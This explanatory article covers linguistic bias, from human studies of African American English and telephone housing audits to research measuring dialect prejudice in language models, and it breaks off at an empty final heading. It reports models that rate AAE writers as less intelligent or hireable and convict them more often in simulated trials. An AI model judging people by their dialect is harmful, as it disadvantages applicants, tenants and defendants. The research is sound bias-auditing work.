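# Linguistic bias in language models and the ethics of judging people by their text

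## What is linguistic bias, and why does a way of writing carry social meaning?

Linguistic bias is the tendency to think less of people, or of their work, because of features of their language that should not affect the judgement. Researchers have mostly studied it in speech, where an accent can keep someone from getting a flat or a job, but writing can trigger it too. The subject has broadened now that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read, score, sort and rewrite people's writing.

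Take one short message in two versions:

> My sister be at work when I call, so I text her. She say she don't mind.

> My sister is usually at work when I call, so I text her. She says she doesn't mind.

The first message is in African American English (AAE), which many African Americans speak. The second reports the same facts in Standard American English (SAE), which US schools, employers and publishers treat as the norm. Neither mentions race or education, but many American readers will guess that a Black person wrote the first, and some will also guess at the writer's schooling or intelligence. The same readers won't picture anyone in particular as the writer of the second. Linguists use the term social meaning for what a linguistic form conveys about its user beyond its literal content.

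People make assumptions about a writer from very small cues. *Language and Discrimination* (Craft, Wright and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which the linguist Staum-Casasanto showed people sentences with spellings such as *mis'* for *mist*. Participants were more likely to attribute those sentences to African American speakers. *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination* (Curzan, Queen and colleagues, 2023) describes how people also take *ain't* as a sign of poor education, and a double negative such as *we don't want none of that* as a sign that the speaker cannot think precisely.

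A verb ending gains social meaning through a process linguists call indexicality, which Craft and colleagues describe as a loop. People hear a form often enough from one group, or in one kind of situation, to connect the two. Listeners then use the form to place a stranger, speakers use it to present themselves as a certain kind of person, and each use strengthens the connection. The form itself does not determine its social meaning. The Brazilian word *favelado*, "slum dweller", has hateful associations with dirt and violence, yet some soccer fans apply it to themselves with pride. People can also learn these connections from film and television, without having met anyone who speaks that way. In animated children's films, the heroes tend to speak mainstream American English, while characters with bad motives more often speak non-standard or foreign-accented English.

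### Varieties, and the one people call correct

A variety, or dialect, is a form of a language that people associate with a region or social group and that has its own regular grammar and vocabulary. Standard forms are varieties too.

AAE has rules, and the message about the sister follows them. The *be* in *my sister be at work* marks something habitual, whereas an AAE speaker could say *my sister at work* to mean that she is there right now. AAE speakers can drop *is* and *are* roughly where SAE speakers can shorten them to *'s* and *'re*. Neither is possible at the end of *I know where she is*. The missing *-s* in *she say* is also regular. Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, note that AAE speakers may also leave the ending off plurals and possessives, and may simplify groups of consonants, which the spelling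 *mis'* imitates. They stress that people learn these features from those around them and that many AAE speakers command more than one variety, so a writer's race does not determine how they write.

A reader who takes habitual *be* for a failed attempt at *is* misunderstands the sentence, and such mistakes can be serious. Craft and colleagues describe a murder case in which a recorded phone call was transcribed as the defendant admitting that he had committed the act. The linguist John Baugh showed from the nasal quality of a vowel that the defendant had said he *ain't* committed it.

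Curzan and colleagues use four stages from the sociolinguist Einar Haugen to describe how a language variety becomes standard. A community selects one variety, usually that of people with status. Its users then extend it to new purposes such as law and science, dictionaries and style guides codify it, and finally schools, media and governments accept it as the norm. This can happen without a committee deciding any of it, and linguistic merit has little to do with which variety is selected. In the early and mid twentieth century, American broadcasters settled on roughly Midwestern speech because it was neither Southern nor Northeastern. Northeastern speech meanwhile lost prestige. Katharine Hepburn used it to play an upper-class character in 1940, but by 1954 Marlon Brando was using New York speech to play a lower-class one.

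A shared standard helps people from different regions understand one another. Standard language ideology is the belief that this standard is also the inherently correct form of the language and that other varieties are poor copies of it. People who speak those other varieties often believe this too. The ideology makes SAE seem to carry no social meaning, although American readers associate it with whiteness and a higher class. *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* (Baugh, 2023) describes a similar error about speech, in which well-educated speakers of a dominant language often believe, always wrongly, that they have no accent. Standard language ideology also has political force. The University of Oregon's *Access and Power in Language Learning* recounts that the school board of Oakland, California, passed a resolution recognising AAE in the 1990s, then reworded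 it under public pressure to stress proficiency in Standard English.

Some of what teachers and editors correct has nothing to do with language variety. Confusing *its* with *it's*, for example, is a slip that exists only in writing, and sometimes autocorrect causes it. Curzan and colleagues point out that readers draw conclusions about laziness and intelligence from these slips too. A writer who proofreads would want to fix the slip, but may have meant to write *my sister be at work*.

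### What counts as bias

The philosopher Uwe Peters, in *The Philosophical Debate on Linguistic Bias*, defines linguistic bias as a conscious or unconscious tendency to view people or their contributions more negatively because of language that one perceives as non-standard, when this "should be irrelevant" to the judgement. The last condition separates bias from reasonable reactions to language. An emergency call centre that rejects an applicant whom callers could not understand may be acting reasonably, since the job depends on being understood. Someone who understands every word of a witness's testimony but believes it less because of the witness's accent is biased, because accent has no bearing on truthfulness. An essay examiner and a landlord can reasonably consider different features of language. The definition leaves open which features are relevant to which decisions, and much of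 the disagreement over particular cases is about this.

Peters then separates several kinds of bias that people often group under one term. He distinguishes bias against varieties that people grew up speaking, such as AAE or working-class English from southern England, from bias against the English of people who learned it after another language. He supports this distinction with a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis of many studies) which found that foreign accents triggered prejudice and regional ones did not. However, his example of a regional difference is American against British English, and neither carries much stigma.

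Linguistic bias also differs between speech and text. Text doesn't record pronunciation, so Peters holds that bias against text can only be a reaction to choices of word and phrase, including grammar and idiom. That fits most second-language writing, but it fits AAE less well, because people who write informally often spell words as they say them, and the experiments with *mis'* show that readers notice these spellings.

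Peters also distinguishes two causes. In stereotype bias, a feature of the text signals the writer's group and activates a prejudice about that group. In disfluency bias, the reader has no such prejudice but finds unfamiliar phrasing harder to process, and the slight irritation this causes affects their judgment. Both can produce the same low rating, but they probably call for different remedies, since familiarity with a language variety should reduce disfluency bias but might not change stereotype bias.

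Peters mainly warns about the evidence behind claims of linguistic bias. Several philosophers have written that second-language users are generally seen as less credible, competent or intelligent, and one called the evidence for accent bias "overwhelming". Peters collected the philosophy articles from 2012 to 2022 that cite experiments on this bias and traced their citations to 27 publications. Most were about accents, many were more than twenty years old, and none of the recent ones he examined in detail dealt with writing.

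Some of the best-known results also look less reliable than citations of them suggest. In a 1992 experiment by Donald Rubin, students heard a lecture by a speaker without a foreign accent while looking at a photograph of a white or an Asian face. Those who saw the Asian face reported an accent and understood less. Rubin attributed this to negative stereotypes, but the mismatch between face and voice may have disrupted comprehension instead. A later study found Chinese-accented English easier to understand alongside an Asian face than a white one, which favours the mismatch explanation. In 2010, Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar found that listeners rated trivia statements as less true when a second-language speaker read them out. Three studies that followed their method did not reproduce the effect.

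The strongest evidence on the other side is a 2012 meta-analysis of 20 studies, in which speakers with standard accents were rated about 0.8 standard deviations higher than speakers with foreign or minority accents, a large gap. Peters objects that the meta-analysis did not correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. He also objects that the participants were judging strangers, whereas in ordinary life people usually know something else about the person, which weakens stereotypes. This second objection is a good one for colleagues in a university department, but it is much weaker when an examiner or a piece of software has only a stranger's text to judge.

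Peters could find only one experiment on writing itself. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues asked scholars to rate the scientific quality of abstracts in two versions with identical content, one in standard academic English and one in understandable but non-standard English. The non-standard versions scored lower overall, but the researchers called the results statistically inconclusive. Of 102 respondents, only 37 rated every abstract and 43 rated none. The researchers had also deliberately made the English worse than that of most second-language scholars they knew. Peters argues that the research does not yet show the bias to be general, though he does not deny that it exists. His argument seems right for human readers of second-language writing.

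### Linguistic profiling and the telephone studies

The evidence on first-language varieties is firmer, because some of it comes from real decisions. Baugh, who is African American, started a research programme after he had trouble renting an apartment near San Francisco. He uses the term "linguistic profiling" for denying people goods, services or opportunities because of how they sound, usually without having seen them.

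In Purnell and colleagues' first experiment, Baugh telephoned landlords who had advertised apartments. He called each landlord three times, at least half an hour apart, once in AAE, once in SAE and once in Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans. He gave a different name and return number each time and always opened with the same sentence. Since one man made all the calls, differences between speakers could not explain the results. The table gives the percentage of calls that led to an appointment.

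| Area | White share of population (1990) | AAE | Chicano English | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7 | 79.3 | 61.9 | 57.6 |
| Oakland | 32.5 | 72.0 | 58.3 | 68.7 |
| San Francisco | 53.6 | 63.5 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| Palo Alto | 84.9 | 48.3 | 31.9 | 63.1 |
| Woodside | 94.7 | 28.7 | 21.8 | 70.1 |

In Woodside, the whitest area, speaking SAE led to an appointment more than twice as often as speaking AAE. In East Palo Alto and Oakland, AAE had the highest success rate of the three varieties. Accounts of this study often omit the second result, but it matters for the theory because it shows that AAE did not carry a fixed penalty everywhere and that the social meaning of a variety depends on who is listening.

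To test whether landlords could have recognised the dialects, the researchers played Baugh's opening sentence to 421 Stanford students, among recordings of other speakers. Between 84 and 91 percent identified each of his three voices as he intended. The researchers then cut the recordings down to the word *hello* and played them to 50 white students in Delaware, who chose the right variety 72 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing. Accuracy was lower for AAE. Listeners recognised 923 of 2,000 AAE hellos, fewer than half, and took 842 of them for SAE. The 72 percent figure, often quoted as proof that one word reveals a speaker's dialect, therefore overstates how well listeners recognised AAE.

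A second audit bears more directly on writing, because it separated accent from grammar. Massey and Lundy, in *Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets*, compared callers in Philadelphia who used white middle-class English, standard grammar with a Black accent, or AAE grammar with the accent. In the spring of 1999, students on a research methods course made 474 calls about 79 rental units. Black callers were less likely than white callers to reach an agent or to hear that a unit was available. Those who used AAE grammar typically had less access than those who had only the accent, and women had less than men. Penn Today's *University of Pennsylvania Study Finds Evidence Of Telephone-Based Discrimination in Housing Rentals* reports that women who used AAE, the worst-placed group, had to make about two calls for every one that a white man made, and that each application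 cost them $32 more. Grammar made little difference to how often agents raised creditworthiness as a possible problem. They did so with 3 percent of white middle-class men, 10 percent of Black men with or without AAE grammar, 21 percent of Black women with the accent alone, and 23 percent of Black women who also used AAE grammar.

Many agents never had to refuse anyone, because callers reached voice mail in nearly half of all cases and an agent could choose not to call back. Baugh reports that in later experiments some landlords let every call go to an answering machine and called back only the white callers. The people they ignored had no way of knowing why, much like someone whose written application goes unanswered.

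### Language models as readers

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that the word that actually came next receives a higher probability. The model learns whatever patterns help with prediction, including grammar, facts, and which phrases tend to appear near which descriptions of people. Developers then put it through post-training, which is meant to make it helpful and inoffensive. Typically they train it on examples of good answers and collect ratings of its own answers, often from people. They use those ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score an answer would get. They then adjust the first model towards answers that score well. The finished product can chat, grade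 an essay, or describe the likely author of a message. Researchers can therefore give it the same message in two varieties of a language and compare what it predicts about the two speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) introduced this method and called it matched guise probing. Landlords in Oakland and Woodside reacted differently to the same voice, but a thousand employers who all rely on one model may react the same way.

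Language models, and simpler programs that learn from text in similar ways, judge people through their writing in a number of places:

- hiring software that ranks CVs, cover letters and written interview answers;
- automated scoring of school essays and of language tests;
- filters that look for abuse in posts and comments;
- detectors that label a text as machine-written, and tools that guess where its writer comes from;
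- chatbots and writing assistants, whose answers and corrections can depend on how the user writes.

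## Do language models judge people by their dialect?

In most tests so far, language models do judge people by their dialect. When researchers give a model the same message in AAE and in SAE and ask about the writer, it tends to describe the AAE writer as less educated, less intelligent and less suited to a good job. The size of the gap varies widely between models and between traits, and for some traits there is hardly any gap. It is harder to tell how this affects a person whose job application or rental enquiry a model reads, because most of the tests measure what a model associates with a way of writing, and few closely resemble a real decision.

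### From recorded voices to prompts

The method comes from an experiment sociolinguists have used on people since the 1960s. In the matched guise technique, one speaker records the same passage twice, in two languages, dialects or accents. Listeners hear both recordings, usually without realising that they come from one person, and rate each "speaker" for traits such as intelligence or honesty. The voice and the content stay the same, so any difference in the ratings must come from the language, dialect or accent. Baugh's telephone calls to landlords followed the same logic, but counted appointments instead of collecting ratings.

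Matched guise probing puts a language model in the listener's place and text in place of the recordings. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, the journal version of the paper that introduced the method, worked in four steps:

1. They took a message in AAE and a version of it in SAE.
2. They put each version into a template such as "a person who says … tends to be". The template mentions neither race nor dialect.
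3. They gave the model the two prompts separately and recorded the probability it assigned to various adjectives as the next word.
4. They compared the two probabilities for each adjective, and repeated this over thousands of messages and several templates, because small changes in a template's wording can shift a model's predictions unpredictably.

They then calculated an association score for each adjective *x*:

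q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(x | AAE text i) / P(x | SAE text i) ]

P(x | AAE text i) is the probability of the adjective after the AAE version of message *i*, P(x | SAE text i) is its probability after the SAE version, and *n* is the number of pairs. The score is positive if the model associates the adjective more with AAE and negative if it associates the adjective more with SAE. Because of the logarithm, a pair in which the adjective is twice as probable after the AAE version cancels out a pair in which it is half as probable.

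Here is the calculation for the word *lazy* with three pairs of messages. All the numbers are invented.

| Pair | Probability after AAE | Probability after SAE | Ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 | 1.10 |

The average of the last column is 0.60, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.8, so in this example *lazy* is typically 1.8 times as probable after the AAE message. But its probability never rises above 0.6 percent, and a model writing freely would hardly ever produce the word after either version. The score can detect associations that a reader of the model's answers would never see. This sensitivity is its main attraction and also the source of some of the objections to it.

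### The 2024 experiments

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models: GPT2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT3.5 and GPT4. All are now old. GPT2 dates from 2019, and the most recent is a June 2023 version of GPT4.

The texts were two sets of tweets. The first paired 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, which isolates the effect of dialect. The second was a sample of 2,000 unpaired AAE and SAE tweets. It is closer to what a firm would see if it screened applicants' social media posts, because people who write differently also tend to write about different things. The two sets gave similar results, so the researchers mostly report them together.

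The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of surveys that began in 1933. Participants chose from a list the five adjectives that best described an ethnic group. Their descriptions of African Americans became more favourable over the decades, up to the 2012 repeat of the survey. The five adjectives that GPT2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*, which were also among the top five in 1933 and 1951. Participants in the early surveys also chose some positive words, such as *musical* and *loyal*, whereas the models' other top adjectives were negative, such as *dirty* and *rude*.

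The researchers then measured overt bias by running the same test with the words "Black" and "white" in place of the tweets. The results were far more positive. GPT3.5 and GPT4 associated African Americans only with favourable adjectives, such as *brilliant*, while their top adjectives for AAE were all unfavourable.

The article's best-known claim is that the models' stereotypes about AAE speakers are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. That comparison is shaky because the survey participants answered a question about African Americans by name, whereas the models reacted to a dialect. Hofmann and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same tweets, and people might have been harsher about the dialect than about the group. The scoring also differs, since survey participants picked the adjectives that fitted best, while the association score ranks adjectives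 by how much more probable they are after AAE than after SAE. The contrast between overt and covert bias within a single model is much more solid, because the researchers scored both the same way.

They also tested whether post-training with human ratings had caused that contrast, by comparing GPT3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT3.5, which had. On a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), the top adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. Those for AAE speakers moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap did grow in this comparison, but it grew because the overt stereotypes improved while the models' reaction to AAE stayed about the same.

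#### Jobs and verdicts

The next experiments used the same tweets to calculate an association score for each of 84 occupations, in the same way as for the adjectives. The average score was small, at −0.046, which means that a typical occupation was between 4 and 5 percent less probable after an AAE text. But more prestigious occupations tended to have weaker associations with AAE. The jobs with the weakest association included professor, psychologist and economist, and those with the strongest included cook, soldier and guard, along with singer, musician and comedian. On average, an occupation with a score 0.1 higher was about 0.8 points lower in prestige, on a scale from 1 to 9. The score accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in prestige.

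In the last pair of experiments, the models judged criminal defendants. The prompt said that a person was accused of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was one of the tweets, presented as something the defendant had said. The researchers compared the probabilities of *convicted* and *acquitted*, after correcting for each word's probability without the tweet, and counted the more probable one as the verdict. The models convicted 68.7 percent of AAE speakers and 62.1 percent of SAE speakers. When the prompt said that the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between life and death, they chose death for 27.7 percent of AAE speakers and 22.8 percent of SAE speakers. The base version of T5 was the exception to this pattern in the death-sentence test. The researchers left T5 out of the conviction test because its vocabulary lacks the words *convicted* and *acquitted*.

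### Ratings and answers from newer models

More recent studies mostly examine how models answer questions, and they cover commercial models sold in 2025 and 2026. The broadest, Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026. Törnberg wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 annoyed or confrontational messages, each in SAE and AAE, and had the models answer yes-or-no questions about them. The table gives the difference in the share of yes answers.

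| Question | Average gap, AAE minus SAE (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a statistically significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 | 11 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | 16 of 19 | 9 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 | 9 |

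The two largest gaps are the hardest to interpret. Many Americans would define a professional tone partly by its use of SAE, so a model that answers no for an AAE text may be accurately describing this convention, even if the convention is unjust. The questions about intelligence and self-discipline are better evidence of bias, because grammar doesn't indicate either trait. The gaps there are smaller, and three models showed no gap or the opposite one. Across all sixteen questions, 121 of the 304 combinations of model and question showed a significant difference. Some individual differences were large. Llama 4 Maverick answered yes to the question about prison for 22 percent of the AAE introductions and none of the SAE ones.

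Törnberg also tested the models with short texts in which only the writer's first name changed. All 19 models were slightly more likely to call a person with a typically Black name hireable than one with a typically white name, by 3 percentage points on average, though the gap was not significant for any single model. With Arab names the advantage was nearly 8 points, and significant for twelve models. Yet the same models rated writers of AAE 30 points lower on the same question. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the kind of bias auditors usually look for but not the less visible kind. An audit that only swapped names would have found no bias against Black applicants in any of these models' hiring judgements.

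His study probably overstates how strongly a model would react to a single text, because he gave the models ten texts at a time, in a random mixture of AAE and SAE. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found that models show more bias when they see both varieties together. The effects were milder when they presented texts one at a time. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and had three models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model, rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. They report the gap between the AAE and SAE ratings as an effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. All three models rated the SAE tweets as more articulate, with effect sizes between 0.59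 and 0.69. For determination the effect was below 0.2 in every model, and in Llama it was indistinguishable from zero. The effects for most other traits fell between those for articulateness and determination.

In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) report similarly uneven results across models from a small replication with 15 pairs of sentences. They told each model to choose three adjectives for the writer from a list of six. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose *lazy* for ten of the AAE sentences and three of the SAE ones, and *dirty* for eight of the AAE sentences and one of the SAE ones. Asked whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE writers and 8 of the SAE writers. Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini chose janitor twice for each variety and described nearly every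 writer as intelligent, although it too chose *lazy* more often for AAE. All three models in the study answered "unlikely" for almost every sentence in both varieties when asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble.

In one prompt, they asked the models for three possible names for the writer. For AAE sentences, Claude Haiku suggested names such as Deshawn, Jamal and Tyrone, which it did not suggest for the SAE versions. Nothing in the sentences mentioned race, so the model had inferred it from the dialect. The other two models gave much the same names for both varieties, but one of them, Llama 3.2, still called writers lazy and stupid more often when they used AAE. A model can apparently judge AAE writers more harshly even when it doesn't suggest Black names for them.

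### Race or prestige?

Unlike SAE, AAE has little prestige, and readers associate it with Black speakers. If a model rates AAE lower than SAE, comparing the two varieties cannot show whether the model is reacting to the low prestige or to the association with Black speakers.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, by Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of race and prestige. The paper won a best paper award at the 2026 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that the title refers to the Book of Judges, in which guards at the Jordan crossings made each man say "shibboleth" and recognised their enemies by their pronunciation. The researchers added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the usual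 comparison of AAE and SAE. Black speakers use both Nigerian varieties, but the standard one has much more prestige in Nigeria. If a model reacts to race, it should mark down AAE and both Nigerian varieties. If it reacts to prestige, it should rate Nigerian Standard English close to SAE and mark down Pidgin along with AAE.

The researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties, and gave them to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The prompts described the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate so that the researchers could test whether the bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. They measured the probability the models assigned to positive adjectives such as *reliable* and negative ones such as *shady*. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that this produced over half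 a million scores, and that the models associated the varieties with different stereotypes.

The design clearly improves on comparing AAE with SAE alone, but it adds complications. Nigerian Standard English differs from SAE in its speakers' nationality as well as their race, so a low score for it could come from prejudice about Nigeria or foreigners. Nigerian Pidgin is also much further from SAE than AAE is, and the models have presumably seen less of it.

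There is a little evidence that language models rate a variety of English lower even when it has prestige in its own country. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba had GPT-4 rate the professionalism of news texts in standard English and in the Nigerian English used by the country's educated elite and broadcasters. The model scored the Nigerian versions lower and marked some of their normal features as errors. Agbeleoba used only four texts and an old model, so the result is only suggestive. Schlosser (2026) reports a similar result for speech in *Accent bias*, where models scored Nigerian speakers below American speakers who had read the same script.

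German dialects make it possible to test for dialect bias without a comparable racial divide between speakers. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German, and paired each with a version in standard German. They showed each pair to ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. The two versions were labelled as the work of "Writer A" and "Writer B". In the association task, the model had to assign each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. In the decision task, it wrote a short profile of each writer and then recommended, for example, which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers.

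Bui and colleagues scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always followed the stereotype and 0 means it showed no preference. For the stereotype that dialect speakers are uneducated, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 on the adjectives and 0.91 on the decisions, so in about 95 of every 100 decisions it recommended the job or course the stereotype suggests. Nearly all the models followed nearly all the stereotypes. The exception was friendliness, the one favourable trait that Germans tend to see in dialect speakers. The models also linked dialect with friendliness in the decision task, but when assigning adjectives they more often described the dialect writer as unfriendly.

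Scores this close to 1 look more dramatic than they are. The model always saw the two writers together and had to choose one, so even a faint preference would give the maximum score if it was consistent. Bui and colleagues also count it as bias when a model places a dialect writer in the countryside, where German dialects do have more speakers. The results on education and carelessness are more troubling, and they show that a model can judge a dialect's writers negatively without any racial stereotype behind it. But prestige alone may not explain the reaction to AAE, because a model could have learned separate prejudices about Bavarian farmers and Black Americans from what people have written about each group.

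The German study also complicates the contrast between overt and covert bias. When Bui and colleagues only told the model that one writer used a German dialect, it usually showed more bias than when it read text in the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues likewise found that, when a model compared two tweets, labelling one as AAE and the other as SAE tended to make the bias worse. The favourable overt results in the 2024 experiments came from prompts that named a race. Developers have evidently trained models to be careful about race, but this training does not seem to extend to the names of dialects.

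### What do these tests measure?

A higher probability for *lazy* after an AAE tweet may only show that a model has learned what people write about AAE speakers, not that it is prejudiced against them. Similarly, a sociologist who knows that many Americans look down on AAE could predict what they would say about its speakers without agreeing with them. On this view, the probe measures knowledge of a stereotype, which a model needs for some legitimate purposes, such as explaining the stereotype.

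The overt results partly answer this objection. The web is full of crude statements about Black people, and GPT4 must have learned those stereotypes too, yet it completes a sentence about Black people with praise. So a stereotype that a model has learned need not determine its predictions about a person, though for AAE it apparently does. Models also follow the stereotypes when researchers ask them for a judgement or a recommendation, as Törnberg and Bui and colleagues did. Asking a model directly about its views is a poor way to predict its behaviour. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), which studied characteristics such as gender and political ideology rather than dialect, found that GPT-4o showed significant bias in 1 of 12 cases when questioned directly, but in 11 of the 12 when it controlled simulated characters who had to act.

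The objection holds for some of the language in this literature, because an association score cannot establish that a model has racist attitudes in the sense that a person does. But whether the model believes the stereotype or merely reproduces it makes little difference to someone whose application it ranks.

#### From probabilities to decisions

A related objection is that the probability of a word is not a decision. Abdullah told Smith that the bias he and Orji measured lies in the probabilities and not in the text the model writes, so ordinary testing will miss it. That matters if a program uses the probabilities directly, for instance to rank tenants by how probable the word *reliable* is. But if a landlord only reads the model's written summary, an association that never affects the text will do no harm. The danger depends on how the software uses the model, which the probe does not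 test.

The tests that do ask for decisions give the model almost no relevant evidence. In the simulated trials, the models convicted 62 percent of SAE speakers on the basis of an unrelated tweet, which no court would do. Hofmann and colleagues deliberately left out other evidence because it would have obscured the effect of dialect. This is a sensible way to find out whether the effect exists, but a bad way to estimate its size in practice. Peters made a similar point about experiments on people, who rely more on stereotypes when judging strangers than when judging colleagues. With a full CV in front of it, a model might pay less attention to dialect, or it might interpret the CV less generously because of it. We cannot tell which from the 6.6-percentage-point difference in conviction rates between dialects.

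#### Are the pairs really equivalent?

All of this assumes that the two texts in a pair differ only in dialect, but some of the pairs that Ullasci and colleagues printed clearly differ in other ways. In one, the SAE writer says "I am exhausted after working all day", and the AAE writer says "I be tired as hell after workin all day". Swearing is not a feature of AAE, so a reader could find the second writer less polite for reasons unrelated to habitual *be*. In another pair, the SAE writer would rather "talk it out instead of fighting", while the AAE writer would "rather talk than throw hands". A third pair has almost no contrast, since the SAE sentence contains *ain't* and the AAE sentence differs from it only in having *doin* for *doing*.

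Törnberg avoided this by applying a fixed list of nine AAE features to his SAE sentences, but the resulting text may not resemble anything an AAE speaker would write. Hofmann and colleagues used real tweets, but paid online workers wrote the SAE versions and may have tidied up the tone while translating. To get around this, Hofmann and colleagues also tested features of AAE one at a time, including habitual *be*, the missing *is* or *are*, *ain't*, and the spelling *-in* for *-ing*. Each of the eight features raised the stereotype score on its own, though by very different amounts, and texts with more of them produced stronger stereotypes. Differences in tone may inflate the results from whole tweets, but they can hardly explain the effects of individual features.

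#### Dialect, mistakes and unfamiliar text

A model might also judge any departure from the standard harshly, including plain mistakes. Hofmann and colleagues checked this with texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with deliberately corrupted texts. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against deviations from SAE could explain the stereotypes. Bui and colleagues ran a similar check in German. They altered about half the words in the standard texts, by changing letters or by deleting, adding or replacing whole words. The models still stereotyped the real dialect more than the altered text on every trait except friendliness. A tougher control would use errors that real people make, such as the misspellings of someone who left school early, because these suggest a particular kind of writer and random damage doesn't.

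A remaining possibility is that models have a counterpart to disfluency bias because they may simply be less familiar with AAE. AAE is less predictable to them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all assigned a higher probability to an SAE continuation of a text than to an AAE one, even when the text so far was in AAE. The results varied more when the models had to choose between the two continuations. After an AAE text, Phi-4 chose SAE about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, and Gemma-3 chose AAE 63 percent of the time. Models therefore differ in how readily they continue in AAE after an AAE text, though these are preferences about language and not judgements of people.

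Hofmann and colleagues found that the larger models they tested predicted AAE text more accurately than the smaller ones but showed stronger covert stereotypes about the people who wrote it. This suggests that unfamiliarity with AAE is not the main cause of the bias, since models that handle AAE better should then be less biased. Bui and colleagues compared large and small models from the same family and also found that the larger one was usually more biased against German dialect writers.

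## Where does the bias come from, and can training remove it?

Language models probably pick up most of this bias from the text they learn to predict, since that text reflects how people describe speakers of different varieties of a language. Researchers have tested several ways to reduce the bias afterwards, and most worked for some models or traits but failed for others. Because almost all the evidence comes from finished models, researchers can locate the bias more easily than they can explain how it got there.

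### What neighbouring words can teach

Researchers first studied this in word embeddings, a simpler technology than today's chatbots. A word embedding gives each word a position in a space with several hundred dimensions. Without being given any definitions, a program works out the positions from which words occur near one another in a large collection of text, so words with similar neighbours end up close together.

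*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined an embedding of 3 million words and phrases from Google News articles. Both the distance and the direction between words reflected meaning. The step from *man* to *woman* was roughly the same as the step from *king* to *queen*, but also as the step from *computer programmer* to *homemaker*.

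Such associations do not come simply from counting which words occur together, so a program can learn a stereotype that nobody has stated. The phrase *male nurse* is several times more common than *female nurse*, presumably because writers mention what they find unusual, yet the embedding placed *nurse* closer to female words than to male ones. It also placed *receptionist* much closer to *softball* than to *football*, probably because both *receptionist* and *softball* have female associations.

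In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016, published in *Science* in 2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan compared an embedding trained on web text with results from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of which ideas people connect automatically. The embedding reproduced a range of human associations, from harmless ones about flowers and insects to ones about race and gender. For example, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) supports that result with a larger set of emotional words.

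A language model also learns from neighbouring words, but it can use whole passages. If the characters in novels who say *she don't* are more often servants than professors, that pattern helps a model predict what follows such a line of dialogue. A model learns a similar association from online comments that mock someone's grammar.

AAE speakers' own writing could counteract this, but models may be trained on too little of it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open collections of training text often underrepresent and misrepresent AAE. One reason may be the filters developers use to remove abusive or low-quality pages before training. Earlier research showed that the list of blocked words for C4, a widely used collection, removes a disproportionate amount of AAE. If filters remove AAE speakers' ordinary messages but keep what other people write about them, the model will learn about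 these speakers mostly from other people's writing.

### Difficulty or stereotype?

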